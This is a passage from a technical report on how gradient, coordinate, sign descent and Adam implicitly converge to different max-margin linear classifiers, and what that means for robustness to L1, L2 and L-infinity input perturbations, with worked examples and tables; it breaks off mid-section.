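With the exponential loss and suitably bounded step sizes, steepest descent in a norm ‖·‖ drives the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ to its largest possible value. Gradient descent thus maximizes the L2 margin, coordinate descent the L1 margin, and sign descent the L-infinity margin, where each margin is named for the norm that divides it. The L-infinity max-margin classifier therefore has the largest margin relative to its largest absolute weight. It is the most robust classifier against an attacker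 with an L1 budget, not an L-infinity budget.

The proof is short if the steps are very small and w starts at zero. Let γ be the best possible smallest margin for a classifier with ‖w‖ = 1, and let u be a classifier that achieves it. Moving w in the direction u raises every example's margin at a rate of at least γ, so the loss falls at a rate of at least γ times its current value. Steepest descent reduces the loss at least as fast. The loss starts at n, the number of examples, so after w has moved a total distance R, it is at most n·exp(−γR). No example's loss exceeds the total, so every margin is at least γR − log n. Since ‖w‖ is at most R, the smallest margin divided by ‖w‖ is at least γ − (log n)/R once R is large enough to make this bound positive. The ratio cannot exceed γ, so it approaches γ as R grows.

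The coordinate descent case was already known from work on AdaBoost, which builds a classifier by adding up the votes of many simple rules. If each coordinate holds the output of one rule, AdaBoost is coordinate descent on the exponential loss. Several authors had shown that it reaches the L1 max-margin direction when its steps are small. Without small steps, it can end in a different direction, as in a 2004 result by Rudin and others, cited by Gunasekar and colleagues, where each step is chosen to reduce the loss as much as possible.

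The loss function also matters. With squared loss, which penalizes the squared difference between w·x and the label, gradient descent from zero finds the solution with the smallest L2 norm. But steepest descent in another norm may not find the solution that is smallest in that norm. Gunasekar and colleagues give an example with two training points and three coordinates in which it fails even with infinitesimal steps. Coordinate descent can also end at a solution with a larger L1 norm than necessary. The link between coordinate descent and the L1 max-margin classifier therefore holds for losses with an exponential tail, but not for all losses.

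### A penalty that shrinks to zero

Rosset, Zhu and Hastie had already arrived at the same classifiers in 2004 without reference to any algorithm. They proved that the direction of the w minimizing the loss plus λ times a power of the Lp norm of w approaches the Lp max-margin classifier as λ goes to zero.

When λ is tiny, the solution has a large norm. Among vectors with the same large norm, the loss depends almost entirely on the smallest margin, because the example with that margin has an exponentially larger loss than the others. The best direction is therefore the one that maximizes the smallest margin. Faghri and colleagues observe that the proof works for every norm, because it only needs convexity. The proof does not cover p < 1, where the penalty is no longer a norm. If λ stays fixed at a positive value, the resulting classifier is generally different, as in the soft-margin support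 vector machine.

### From optimization to robustness

Faghri and colleagues combined these results with the equivalence between maximum margin and maximum robustness. Coordinate descent on an ordinary loss therefore leads to the linear classifier most robust to L-infinity perturbations of the training points, even though training uses no attacks. Gradient descent does the same for L2 perturbations, and sign descent for L1 perturbations. Vanishing L1, L2 and L-infinity penalties give the same three classifiers, respectively.

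This has a practical advantage over adversarial training, which requires a value of ε in advance. In the linear experiments by Faghri and colleagues, adversarial training found the maximally robust classifier only when they supplied the largest ε that any classifier could withstand. Without this number, one has to train at many values of ε and compare. (The algorithm also affects the result of adversarial training itself, which *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2024) analyses for steepest descent.)

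The experiments testing the predictions used training points with d = 100 coordinates drawn from a standard normal distribution, labelled by a linear rule whose weights also came from a normal distribution. The ratio d/n of coordinates to training points ranged from 1 to 32, so the smallest datasets had only about three points. Each setting was run with three random seeds. A classifier's robustness radius was estimated as the size of the largest perturbation that left every training point correctly classified. Coordinate descent and the L1 penalty gave the largest L-infinity radius, and sign descent and the L-infinity penalty gave the largest L1 radius.

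For L2 perturbations, the paper's description of the results pairs coordinate descent with the L2 penalty. This appears to be a slip for gradient descent, the method given in the paper's corollary and in a later figure caption.

The differences between the methods grew with d/n. An extreme case, a single training point with 100 normally distributed coordinates, shows why. The L1 max-margin classifier uses only the largest coordinate, and its L-infinity radius is the size of that coordinate, typically about 2.7. The L2 max-margin classifier has a radius of ‖x‖₂²/‖x‖₁, or about 1.25. With more points, a single coordinate can no longer separate them all, and the L1 classifier must also rely on weaker ones.

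A theorem already establishes the ranking of the limits, so the experiment mainly checks that the algorithms get close to them in 10,000 steps. Coordinate descent converged more slowly than gradient descent and fell slightly short of the exact solution. The L1 penalty also fell slightly short, because numerical errors prevented the use of very small values of λ. The labelling rule used all 100 coordinates, so the data had no sparse signal, and a sparse classifier with the best training radius may still predict new labels poorly.

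### How the network's structure changes the norm

Gradient descent may not find the L2 max-margin classifier if the weights w are products of other parameters. Faghri and colleagues consider a two-layer linear convolutional network. The network computes a weighted sum w·x and builds w by sliding one set of parameters across another. Gradient descent on these parameters minimizes the L1 norm of the Fourier coefficients of w, which measure how strongly w varies at each frequency. The resulting classifier is the most robust to an attacker who can change each Fourier coefficient of the input by a limited amount.

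This does not make the solution robust to changes in single coordinates. In the exact example with one strong coordinate of size 1 and 10,000 weak ones of size 0.01, the input's largest Fourier coefficient is about 1.01, at frequency zero, and all the others are about 0.0099. The solution therefore uses only frequency zero, so it weights all 10,001 coordinates equally. Its L-infinity radius is the average of the input's coordinates, 0.0101.

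Faghri and colleagues also tested the Fourier attack on deep networks that classify CIFAR-10 images, including networks trained to resist L-infinity or L2 perturbations. All had almost zero accuracy when the attacker could change each Fourier coefficient by up to 20/255.

Parameterizing the weights differently could give gradient descent an L1 bias. Soudry and colleagues describe follow-up work which suggests that, for linear classifiers whose weights are homogeneous polynomials in the parameters, gradient descent often tends to minimize the L2 norm of the parameters. Suppose each weight is wⱼ = aⱼ² − bⱼ². For a given wⱼ, the smallest value of aⱼ² + bⱼ² is |wⱼ|, so minimizing the L2 norm of the parameters also minimizes the L1 norm of w. This result is weaker than the one for coordinate descent, because the general theory guarantees only a point that satisfies the first-order conditions for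 a minimum.

### Three algorithms on the exact example

In the exact example, all three steepest-descent methods reach their final direction after one step from zero. Gradient descent adds a multiple of (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) at each step. Coordinate descent changes only the first weight, whose partial derivative is 100 times as large as any other. Sign descent adds the same amount to every weight.

| Algorithm | Direction of w | L-infinity radius | L2 radius | L1 radius |
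|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient descent | (1, 0.01, …, 0.01) | 0.0198 | 1.41 | 2 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 0.0101 | 1.01 | 101 |

Each algorithm gives the largest robust radius against one type of attacker. Sign descent produces equal weights with a margin of 1 + 100 = 101, and an attacker with an L1 budget can lower that margin by at most one unit per unit of change. But the L1 norm of the weights is 10,001, so an L-infinity attacker needs only ε = 101/10,001 to reduce the margin to zero. This is about half the radius of the L2 max-margin classifier and a hundredth of the largest possible radius.

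Sign descent does even worse when the weak coordinates are weaker. It uses each coordinate's sign but not its size, so all the weights stay equal. If the weak coordinates have size 0.001, the L-infinity radius is 0.0011, compared with 0.092 for gradient descent. On any separable dataset, the L2 max-margin classifier achieves at least 1/√d of the best possible radius, but the L-infinity max-margin classifier is only guaranteed 1/d. This example approaches the 1/d bound as the weak coordinates shrink.

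### Adam on the full dataset and on single examples

Adam, one of the most widely used algorithms for training neural networks, keeps a running average of the gradient and another of the squared gradient for each weight. It divides the first by the square root of the second to obtain the step. If the gradient changes slowly, this quotient is close to +1 or −1, whatever the gradient's size, so Adam behaves much like sign descent. Soudry and colleagues trained a linear classifier on a small two-dimensional dataset with one coordinate stretched by a factor of 20. After two million passes through the data, Adam had not reached the L2 max-margin direction, unlike gradient descent.

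*The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam approaches the maximum L-infinity margin in logistic regression when it computes each gradient from the full dataset and the learning rate (step size) decreases suitably. For a broad class of such learning rates, it does so in polynomial time. In practice, people nearly always train on small batches, and Baek, Song and Yun (2025) found in *Implicit Bias of Per-Sample Adam on Separable Data* that this can change the limit. On ten points with 50 normally distributed coordinates, full-batch Adam converged to the L-infinity max-margin classifier, while Adam with one example per step converged to a different direction, closer to the L2 max-margin classifier.

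Full-batch and per-sample Adam differ because of the division in Adam's update. In full-batch training, the numerator and denominator both have the size of the summed gradient in each coordinate, so the steps are about equal. With one example per step, the denominator combines the squared gradients of individual examples, which do not cancel each other as the gradients can. Baek and colleagues constructed datasets in which all coordinates of any one example have the same absolute value. The denominator is then nearly the same for every weight, so the division no longer equalizes the steps. They prove that per-sample Adam reaches the L2 max-margin classifier on such data, provided that the loss goes to zero and the learning rate follows a suitable schedule. On general data, the limit depends on the dataset. Signum, a version of sign descent with momentum, keeps its L-infinity bias for any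 batch size if the momentum is strong enough.

Small batches make no difference in the exact example, because every data point contributes the same vector yᵢxᵢ. The gradient for a weak coordinate is always 0.01 times the gradient for the strong one, and this factor cancels when Adam divides each coordinate's average gradient by its root-mean-square gradient. Per-sample Adam therefore also ends with equal weights and a radius of 0.0101.

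These results leave out the small constant that software adds to Adam's denominator to prevent division by zero. As the loss and gradients go to zero, this constant eventually dominates the denominator. Adam's steps then become proportional to the gradient, and earlier work had shown that the limit is the L2 max-margin classifier. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports that the classifier changes much later than the steps do, so full-batch Adam can already be taking steps like those of gradient descent while its classifier is still close to the L-infinity max-margin classifier. For learning rates that decay more slowly than 1/t, the steps change in polylogarithmic time and the classifier in polynomial time. For a rate of 1/t, the steps take polynomial time and the classifier exponential time. In the exact example, the change to the L2 classifier would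 only raise the radius from 0.0101 to 0.0198.

The learning-rate schedule can also affect the limit. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, analyse full-batch Adam, without the small constant, for a learning rate proportional to t^α. For a linear classifier trained directly on w:

- If α is negative, so that the rate decays, Adam has an L-infinity bias.
- If α is between 0 and 1/2, which includes a constant rate, they prove the same bias on the condition that the gradient settles into a direction with no zero entries.
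- If α is above 1/2, so that the rate grows quickly, no single measure of size describes the limit for every dataset and starting point. Adam instead maximizes a weighted L2 margin whose weights depend on the course of training.

The thresholds are lower for networks with more layers. A linear network with three or more layers still computes a weighted sum of its inputs, but a constant learning rate is enough to make the limit depend on the course of training. None of these results shows that Adam has a general bias towards the L1 margin.

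Equal weights can also reduce accuracy on new data without any attack. Kim, Song and Yun (2026), in *From Geometry to Generalization*, studied a model with many classes, each with inputs normally distributed around a class mean. With full-batch Adam or sign descent, the weights for each class approach the signs of the class mean's coordinates, so they have nearly equal absolute values and point about 37 degrees away from the mean. A form of gradient descent that rescales each class's update to the same Euclidean length recovers the mean's direction, and it is more accurate when the noise is equally strong in every coordinate.

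The order can reverse if the coordinates with the largest means also have the most noise. Weights proportional to the mean are then too large on the noisy coordinates, so equal weights work better. Kim and colleagues show that randomly rotating such data restores the original order, because Adam's limit depends on the coordinate axes.

### How long the convergence takes

All these theorems describe a limit, and training may stop long before w gets close to it. For gradient descent, Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls as 1/t, but the gap between the current L2 margin and the maximum shrinks only as 1/log t. Halving the gap therefore requires roughly squaring the number of steps.

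In the earlier two-dimensional example, with training points (1, 0.2) and (1, 3), the L2 max-margin classifier is proportional to (1, 0.2) and has an L-infinity radius of 0.87. One can calculate the exact path of gradient descent on the exponential loss when it starts from zero and takes very small steps. When the step sizes add up to about 17,000, the loss is only 0.00006, but the second weight is still 0.3 times the first, and the radius is 0.82. The ratio reaches 0.25 and the radius 0.84 when the step sizes add up to about 260 million, by which time the loss is 4 × 10⁻⁹.

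Coordinate descent is also slow on these points. It first raises the second weight to about 0.33, because the second coordinate initially has the larger partial derivative, and then changes only the first weight. The unwanted second weight remains, but its share of the L1 norm shrinks as the first weight grows. The radius is 0.975 at a total of 17,000 and approaches 1 in the limit. Even this early classifier is more robust than any that gradient descent reaches on these data, including in the limit.

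Convergence is slow because the steps shrink along with the gradient. The bound γ − (log n)/R depends on R, the distance w has travelled, which grows only logarithmically with ordinary steps. Soudry and colleagues cite a version of gradient descent that rescales the gradient, and with it the gap shrinks as log t/√t.

A rising validation loss, a common signal to stop training, can be misleading here. As w grows, the loss increases on every validation example the classifier gets wrong, even if the number of errors falls. In an experiment by Soudry and colleagues on a CIFAR-10 network, the validation loss rose from 0.77 after 200 passes through the data to 1.18 after 4,000, while the error rate fell from 11.1 to 8.9 per cent. For a linear classifier, one can instead track the L-infinity radius on the training data.

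## One signal coordinate among thousands of noise coordinates

Gradient descent on separable data leads to the L2 max-margin classifier, which was fragile in the examples above because it relied on coordinates weakly related to the label. Many datasets also contain coordinates with no relation to the label. For example, a study might measure 10,000 genes in 100 patients when only one gene is related to the disease. Giving weight to the other genes can't help with new patients, but it can help a great deal on the training data. Each patient's irrelevant genes form a chance pattern, and a classifier with more coordinates than examples can use these patterns to recognize individual patients.

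The L2 max-margin classifier puts weight on the noise coordinates even when the signal coordinate separates the classes perfectly. The resulting classifier can be over 99 per cent accurate on new data but fail under tiny L-infinity perturbations.

### The model and its L2 solution

Let each input consist of one signal coordinate and D noise coordinates, which are independent of the label:

x = (μy, σξ).

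The label y is +1 or −1, μ > 0 is the signal strength, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and ξ is a vector of D independent standard normal variables. The training set has n examples, and D is much larger than n. The running example has n = 100, D = 10,000, μ = 5 and σ = 1.

A classifier that uses only the signal coordinate is correct on every input and has an L-infinity radius of μ at each one. Ignoring the other coordinates does not reduce accuracy here, but it does in the models where those coordinates carry a weak signal.

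The formulas below for the L2 max-margin classifier were calculated for this report and do not come from a published source. They are approximate because they treat the noise vectors of different training points as exactly orthogonal, each with squared length σ²D.

Multiplying an input by its label gives yᵢxᵢ = (μ, σζᵢ), where ζᵢ = yᵢξᵢ is also a standard normal vector. The support vector machine's weight vector w is a combination of these vectors with non-negative coefficients. Under the approximation, all n vectors have the same length and every pair has inner product μ². By symmetry, the coefficients are equal, so w is a multiple of the sum of the yᵢxᵢ.

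The margin of this sum at training point i has two parts. The signal coordinate contributes μ² for each of the n points in the sum, or nμ² in total. The noise contributes σ²D, because ζᵢ overlaps only with itself. Scaling the smallest margin to 1 gives

w = (y₁x₁ + … + y_n x_n) / (nμ² + σ²D).

Shamir (2023), in *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting*, studies a more general model, with an arbitrary distribution on a few coordinates and high-dimensional noise on the rest. When the noise vectors are exactly orthogonal, the L2 max-margin weights v on the first few coordinates minimize

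‖v‖₂² + Σᵢ max(0, 1 − mᵢ)²/‖noise of point i‖₂²,

where mᵢ is the part of the margin at point i that comes from those coordinates. With a single signal coordinate, this becomes v² + n(1 − μv)²/(σ²D) as long as μv is at most 1. The minimum is at v = nμ/(nμ² + σ²D), which agrees with the first entry of w above.

### Training points and new points

The size of the weights is easiest to see without the scaling factor, so let w be just the sum of the yᵢxᵢ. The weight on the signal coordinate is then nμ = 500. The weight on a noise coordinate is the sum of n normal numbers. It has a standard deviation of σ√n = 10 and an average absolute value of √(2/π) times this, or about 8. The signal weight is more than 60 times as large as a typical noise weight, but there are 10,000 noise weights. The L1 norm is about

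nμ + √(2/π)σD√n ≈ 500 + 79,800 = 80,300,

and the signal coordinate accounts for only 0.6 per cent of it.

The margin at every training point is nμ² + σ²D = 2,500 + 10,000 = 12,500. The L-infinity radius on the training data is therefore

(nμ² + σ²D) / (nμ + √(2/π)σD√n) ≈ 0.156.

On a new point, the classifier loses the second part of the margin. The new noise vector is independent of the ones in the sum, so it contributes 0 on average, with a standard deviation of σ²√(nD) = 1,000. The signal still contributes 2,500. The prediction is correct if the total is positive, which happens with probability

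Φ(√n μ²/(σ²√D)) = Φ(2.5) ≈ 99.4 per cent,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

A typical new point has a margin of nμ² = 2,500, and dividing by the L1 norm of the weights gives a radius of 2,500/80,300, or about 0.031. An attacker with ε = 0.05 can reduce any margin by about 4,014, which lowers the average margin on new points to about −1,514. Because the margins have a standard deviation of 1,000, only 6.5 per cent of new points keep a positive margin.

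| | L2 max-margin classifier | Signal coordinate alone |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest Euclidean margin on the training data | 11.2 | 5 |
| L-infinity radius on the training data | 0.156 | 5 |
| Accuracy on new points | 99.4% | 100% |
| Typical L-infinity radius on new points | 0.031 | 5 |
| Robust accuracy on new points at ε = 0.05 | 6.5% | 100% |

An attack with ε = 0.05 changes each noise coordinate by a twentieth of its standard deviation and the signal coordinate by 1 per cent. It can't flip the prediction for any training point, because the training radius is three times ε. So a robustness test on the training data would make the classifier look more robust than it is.

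The two classifiers' radii differ by a factor of 32 on the training points, which is within the limit of about 50 for this number of coordinates. On new points, where the limit doesn't apply, they typically differ by a factor of about 160.

### Why the support vector machine fits the noise

The signal coordinate alone, with weights w = (1, 0, …, 0), gives a Euclidean margin of 5. Suppose we add t times the sum of the noise vectors ζᵢ to w. Each training margin rises by 10,000t, because ζᵢ has a squared length of about 10,000. The added vector has a Euclidean length of 1,000t and is perpendicular to the signal coordinate, so the L2 norm of the weights becomes √(1 + (1,000t)²). For small t, the margin grows in proportion to t, while the norm grows only in proportion to t². Adding a small enough multiple of the noise vectors therefore improves the Euclidean margin, however strong the signal.

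The best value is t = 0.002, which gives a margin of 25 and an L2 norm of 2.24, for a ratio of 11.2. Four-fifths of each training point's margin comes from that point's own noise.

The L1 norm rises by about 79,800t, so at t = 0.002 it has grown from 1 to about 161, while the margin has grown only from 5 to 25.

The support vector machine depends so heavily on the training noise that reversing the sign of the noise in every training point would change each margin to 2,500 − 10,000 = −7,500. The classifier would get all 100 altered points wrong, even though the altered dataset is exactly as probable as the original. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (2019) uses almost the same model, with a few separating coordinates and more noise coordinates than examples. Its classifier is trained with a gradient step, which also adds up the yᵢxᵢ. Uniform convergence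 bounds are a standard tool for limiting the gap between training and test error for a whole set of classifiers at once, but they guarantee almost nothing about this classifier, even though it predicts new labels well.

Stopping gradient descent early doesn't avoid the problem here. When the weights start at zero, all margins are zero, so the first step is already proportional to the sum of the yᵢxᵢ.

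Noise weights can greatly reduce robustness without hurting accuracy. Shamir proves that under suitable conditions, the noise coordinates have no effect on the predictions of the L2 max-margin classifier in the limit of large n and D. These conditions keep the length of a noise vector bounded as D grows, which corresponds to σ = 1/√D. With n = 100, μ = 1 and a million such noise coordinates, the formulas above give an accuracy indistinguishable from 100 per cent but a typical radius of 0.012 on new points. With 100 million coordinates, the radius falls to 0.0013 because the L1 norm of the noise weights grows as √D.

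### How accurate the approximation is

In 10,000 dimensions, two independent noise vectors are nearly orthogonal. Their inner product has a standard deviation of 100, while each has a squared length of about 10,000. But each training point has small inner products with 99 others, and their sum has a standard deviation of almost 1,000. The plain sum of the yᵢxᵢ therefore has margins that vary by about 8 per cent from point to point, and the L2 max-margin classifier uses slightly unequal coefficients to make the margins equal.

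The required coefficients vary around their common value with a standard deviation of about √(n/D) of that value, or 10 per cent. A training point stops being a support vector only if its required coefficient is negative, and zero is ten standard deviations below the common value. The largest of n such deviations is typically about √(2 ln n) standard deviations, so all coefficients should stay positive when D is greater than 2n ln n.

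*Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features* (Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu, 2021) proves that this is the exact threshold for large n when all coordinates are independent and standard normal. The probability that every training point is a support vector approaches 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The signal coordinate doesn't change the condition, because it adds μ² to every inner product, which leaves the ratios between the coefficients unchanged. For n = 100 the threshold is about 920, far below 10,000.

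When every training point is a support vector, all margins are equal, and the L2 max-margin classifier is the weight vector with the smallest L2 norm that satisfies w·xᵢ = yᵢ for every i. This vector also solves ordinary least squares regression. *Classification vs regression in overparameterized regimes* (2020) introduced this link to analyse the support vector machine and found that the classifier can predict new labels well even when every training point is a support vector. *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions* (2020) extended the result to more general data.

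The link gives a simple correction to the approximation. For normally distributed noise, known formulas for random matrices give a Euclidean noise margin with roughly D − n in place of D. In the running example, this lowers the margin from 11.18 to 11.14 and raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 from 6.5 to about 6.7 per cent. These changes are small, so the approximation is better here than the general theory guarantees. Shamir's limit theorems require D to grow faster than about n³ log D for this kind of noise, and n³ alone is a million here, far larger than D.

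The noise probably doesn't need to be normal either. Ardeshir and colleagues ran 400 trials at each combination of n and D for six distributions, some discrete or heavily skewed. For each distribution, the transition to every point being a support vector occurred near D = 2n ln n.

### When the L1 solution is exactly the signal coordinate

For the L1 max-margin classifier, one can find the solution without assuming orthogonal noise. Write the weights as w = (a, v), where a is the weight on the signal coordinate and v contains the D noise weights. The margin at training point i is aμ + σ(ζᵢ·v). The signal contributes the same amount at every point, so the smallest margin is

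aμ + σ minᵢ(ζᵢ·v).

Let γ₁ be the L1 margin of the noise alone, meaning the largest value of minᵢ(ζᵢ·v) for any v with ‖v‖₁ = 1. Now scale w so that |a| + ‖v‖₁ = 1. The smallest margin is then at most

|a|μ + ‖v‖₁σγ₁,

which is a weighted average of μ and σγ₁. If μ > σγ₁, this average is largest when all the weight is on μ. The L1 max-margin classifier is then exactly (1, 0, …, 0), and no other solution exists. It has a radius of μ on the training data and on every new point.

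If μ < σγ₁, the average is largest when a = 0. The L1 max-margin classifier then puts no weight on the signal and labels new points no better than chance. It combines signal and noise only if μ = σγ₁.

The L1 margin is the larger of μ and σγ₁, but the same argument gives a different result for the L2 norm. If γ₂ is the L2 margin of the noise alone, the best L2 margin is the largest value of aμ + bσγ₂ with a² + b² = 1, which is √(μ² + σ²γ₂²). This is always larger than μ, and reaching it always requires some weight on the noise. In the running example, γ₂ is about √(D/n) = 10, so the best L2 margin is √(25 + 100), or about 11.2.

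To use the L1 condition, we need a bound on γ₁. The smallest of the n values ζᵢ·v is at most their average, which equals ζ̄·v, where ζ̄ is the average of the noise vectors. Since ‖v‖₁ = 1, this is at most the largest absolute entry of ζ̄. Each entry of ζ̄ is normal with a standard deviation of 1/√n, and the largest of D such entries rarely exceeds √(2 ln(2D)/n). So it is enough that

μ > σ√(2 ln(2D)/n),

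which is 0.445 in the running example. The guarantee holds for at least 91 per cent of training sets at this exact value and for more than 99 per cent at μ = 0.5. A signal of μ = 5 is more than ten times as strong as necessary.

By linear programming duality, of the kind Ardeshir and colleagues use, γ₁ is the smallest L-infinity norm of any weighted average of the ζᵢ with non-negative weights. Equal weights give an upper bound on γ₁, and choosing the weights to suit the data can lower that bound. The sum of the ζᵢ is a candidate for v, and its L1 margin of about √(π/2)/√n = 0.125 is a lower bound. The switch from noise to signal must therefore occur between about 0.125 and 0.445. A standard comparison method for random Gaussian matrices gives a sharper estimate of about 0.29.

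Below the switch, the L1 max-margin classifier fits the noise too, but needs at most 100 of the 10,000 noise coordinates. For pure noise, Ardeshir and colleagues conjecture that the L1 classifier gives all training points the same margin only when D is much larger than n log n. Their preliminary simulations support this and don't rule out that D must grow exponentially with n.

Coordinate descent also selects the signal coordinate at its first step if μ is large enough. That step changes the weight of the coordinate where the average of yᵢxᵢ is largest in absolute value. The average is μ for the signal coordinate and σ times an entry of ζ̄ for a noise coordinate, so μ must exceed the absolute value of every noise average. All training margins then remain equal, so every later step selects the signal coordinate again.

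### Removing noise from the average

The signal coordinate is also the best choice on the full distribution, even if it is noisy itself. In *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020) study inputs that are normally distributed around a mean of yμ, where μ is now a vector and every coordinate is equally noisy. If μ has only one nonzero entry and ε is smaller than that entry, the classifier with the highest robust accuracy against an L-infinity attacker uses only that coordinate, even when nonlinear classifiers are allowed. When the two classes are equally common, this classifier predicts the sign of the coordinate. Otherwise it uses a threshold that favours the more common class and depends on ε.

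For a general mean vector, Dobriban and colleagues find the best linear classifier by soft-thresholding the mean, which moves each entry towards zero by ε, stopping at zero. In practice the mean is unknown, but one can apply the same operation to the average of yᵢxᵢ over the training set. The resulting weights minimize the average of −y(w·x) under the worst perturbation of the training points, among all weights with an L2 norm of at most 1.

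This average is proportional to the approximate L2 max-margin solution, so the support vector machine in the noise-coordinate model is essentially this average without thresholding. The signal entry of the average is 5, and the noise entries have a standard deviation of 0.1. Soft-thresholding at 0.05 removes 38 per cent of the noise entries and shrinks the others, which raises robust accuracy at ε = 0.05 from 6.5 to about 77 per cent. A threshold of 0.1 raises it above 99.9 per cent, even though this threshold is twice the size of the attack.

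The larger threshold works better because the mean is estimated from a finite sample, which makes its noise entries nonzero. In the true mean they would all be zero, and any small threshold would work. To remove them all from the estimated mean, the threshold must exceed the largest noise entry, which is usually below 0.445. The same bound guarantees that the L1 max-margin classifier uses only the signal.

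### From inaccurate to fragile to robust

How well the support vector machine does depends on the strength of the signal. Since the noise contributes nothing to the margin of a typical new point, the radius there is μ multiplied by the signal coordinate's share of the L1 norm. This share is

μ√n / (μ√n + √(2/π)σD),

and it is also the fraction of the best possible radius that the classifier retains. The table gives values for n = 100, D = 10,000 and σ = 1. The L1 max-margin classifier has perfect accuracy and a radius of μ in every row, with a probability of more than 99 per cent in the first.

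| μ | Accuracy of the L2 max-margin classifier | Its typical L-infinity radius on new points | Fraction of the best radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 51.0% | 0.0003 | 0.06% |
| 1 | 54.0% | 0.0013 | 0.13% |
| 3 | 81.6% | 0.011 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 99.4% | 0.031 | 0.6% |
| 10 | Over 99.99% | 0.12 | 1.2% |
| 100 | Over 99.99% | 11 | 11% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.99% | 556 | 56% |

When the signal is weak, the support vector machine is inaccurate even without an attack. Its accuracy reaches 84 per cent when μ equals σ(D/n)^(1/4), which is about 3.2. When μ is between roughly 0.3 and 3.2, the L1 max-margin classifier typically labels every new point correctly, while the support vector machine makes many mistakes.

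The support vector machine is accurate but fragile once the signal strength μ reaches about 4 or 5. The fragility cannot be seen from test accuracy, which is already close to 100 per cent. The classifier retains half of the best radius only when μ reaches √(2/π)σD/√n, or about 800, so the accurate but fragile range spans more than a factor of 150. This range widens as the number of coordinates D grows, because its lower end increases only as D^(1/4) while its upper end is proportional to D.

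A large absolute radius requires less. At μ = 29, a typical new point stays correctly classified under changes of up to about 1 in every coordinate, or one standard deviation of the noise. This may be enough in practice, although a classifier that used only the signal coordinate would tolerate changes of up to 29.

With μ = 5, increasing the training examples from 100 to 400 raises the retained fraction from only 0.6 to 1.2 per cent. Doubling the noise coordinates to 20,000 while keeping 100 examples halves the typical radius to 0.016 and lowers accuracy to 96.1 per cent.

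### Irrelevant features and the number of examples

The two accuracy conditions depend very differently on D. The support vector machine's accuracy depends on μ²√(n/D)/σ², so the number of examples must grow in proportion to the number of noise coordinates to keep accuracy constant. The L1 condition requires only that n exceed 2(σ/μ)² ln(2D), which grows logarithmically. For μ = 3 and σ = 1, the numbers of examples are:

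| Noise coordinates | Examples for the L2 max-margin classifier to reach 97.7% accuracy | Examples that satisfy the L1 condition |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 490 | 3 |
| 20,000 | About 990 | 3 |
| 1,000,000 | About 49,000 | 4 |

Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, established this contrast between linear and logarithmic growth for a much broader range of problems. The paper covers accuracy but not attacks. Its L1 result is for logistic regression that limits the L1 norm of the weights and uses held-out data to choose the limit. If some classifier predicts well with only a few features (coordinates), this method achieves nearly the same average loss as that classifier. The number of examples it needs grows logarithmically with the total number of features and at most polynomially with the other quantities, such as the number of relevant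 features and the size of their weights.

The negative result covers every rotationally invariant learning algorithm. Such an algorithm makes the same predictions when we rotate all the training inputs and the test input in the same way. Support vector machines with the usual kernels and logistic regression with an L2 penalty are both rotationally invariant. Ng proves that for each such algorithm there is a problem in which the label depends only on whether the first feature exceeds a threshold, but the number of examples the algorithm needs grows at least linearly with the number of features.

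The proof starts from a known result in learning theory that, for any learning algorithm, some linear classification problem in d dimensions requires a number of examples proportional to d. The correct rule in that problem may use all the features, but one can rotate the inputs so that the rule depends only on the first coordinate. A rotationally invariant algorithm performs exactly the same on the rotated problem, so it still needs a number of examples proportional to d, even though one coordinate is now sufficient.

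The result concerns the worst case, so the support vector machine can still succeed on some problems with one relevant feature. In the noise-coordinate model, for example, it is accurate when μ is large. Ng discusses this point in relation to the well-known success of support vector machines in high dimensions. Adding irrelevant features doesn't reduce the margin between the classes, but it increases the distances between data points, and the standard guarantees depend on the ratio of the margin to these distances. In the running example, the signal gives a margin of 5, while two points with opposite labels are typically about 142 apart.

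Rotational invariance also helps explain the fragility. The support vector machine doesn't depend on the choice of coordinate axes, and its Euclidean radius stays the same under any rotation. But an L-infinity attacker's limits apply along the axes, so the L-infinity radius depends on how the weights are spread across them. The L1 norm depends on the axes in the same way.

In Ng's simulations, the inputs were normally distributed and only one feature affected the label. With 100 examples, 30 of them held out to choose the strength of the penalty, logistic regression with an L1 penalty remained accurate as the number of features rose to 1,000. With an L2 penalty, its error rate rapidly approached 50 per cent. The pattern was the same with three relevant features, with features whose relevance decreased exponentially, and with 200 examples. The noise-coordinate formula gives an error rate similar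 to the L2 result, although the set-ups differ. It is about 42 per cent for 100 examples and 1,000 noise coordinates if μ is 0.8, the average absolute value of a standard normal number.

In these simulations, the relevant feature could be close to zero, where the label was uncertain, whereas in the noise-coordinate model it is always μ or −μ. This difference matters for the L1 max-margin classifier because, according to *Tight bounds for maximum ℓ1-margin classifiers* (2022), it overfits to examples near the decision boundary.

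## When the L1 max-margin classifier loses its advantage, 2021 to 2024

If the signal coordinate has the same strength at every input, and that strength is above a threshold, the L1 max-margin classifier ignores thousands of noise coordinates. Measured quantities usually vary in strength. If the label is the sign of a coordinate that can take any value, including values close to zero, a classifier that uses only this coordinate still labels every input correctly, but its L-infinity radius is tiny at the training points nearest the boundary. The L1 max-margin classifier maximizes the smallest training radius, so it puts weight on noise coordinates to move those points away from the boundary.

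### Training points near the boundary

Suppose the label is the sign of the first coordinate, and the training set has two points labelled +1, (0.01, 1) and (1, −0.2). The weights (1, 0) have a radius of only 0.01 at the first point. The L1 max-margin weights, about (0.55, 0.45), have a radius of 0.46 at both points. But if the coordinates of new inputs are independent standard normal variables, the L1 max-margin classifier mislabels 22 per cent of the inputs.

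The same thing happens in high dimensions. If the signal coordinate in the running example, with 100 training points and 10,000 noise coordinates, is a standard normal variable whose sign is the label instead of a fixed ±5, the smallest of the 100 signals is typically about 0.01 in absolute value. The noise coordinates alone allow an L1 margin of about 0.29, so a classifier that ignores the signal can have a much larger training radius than one that uses only the signal.

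The L1 max-margin classifier combines signal and noise:

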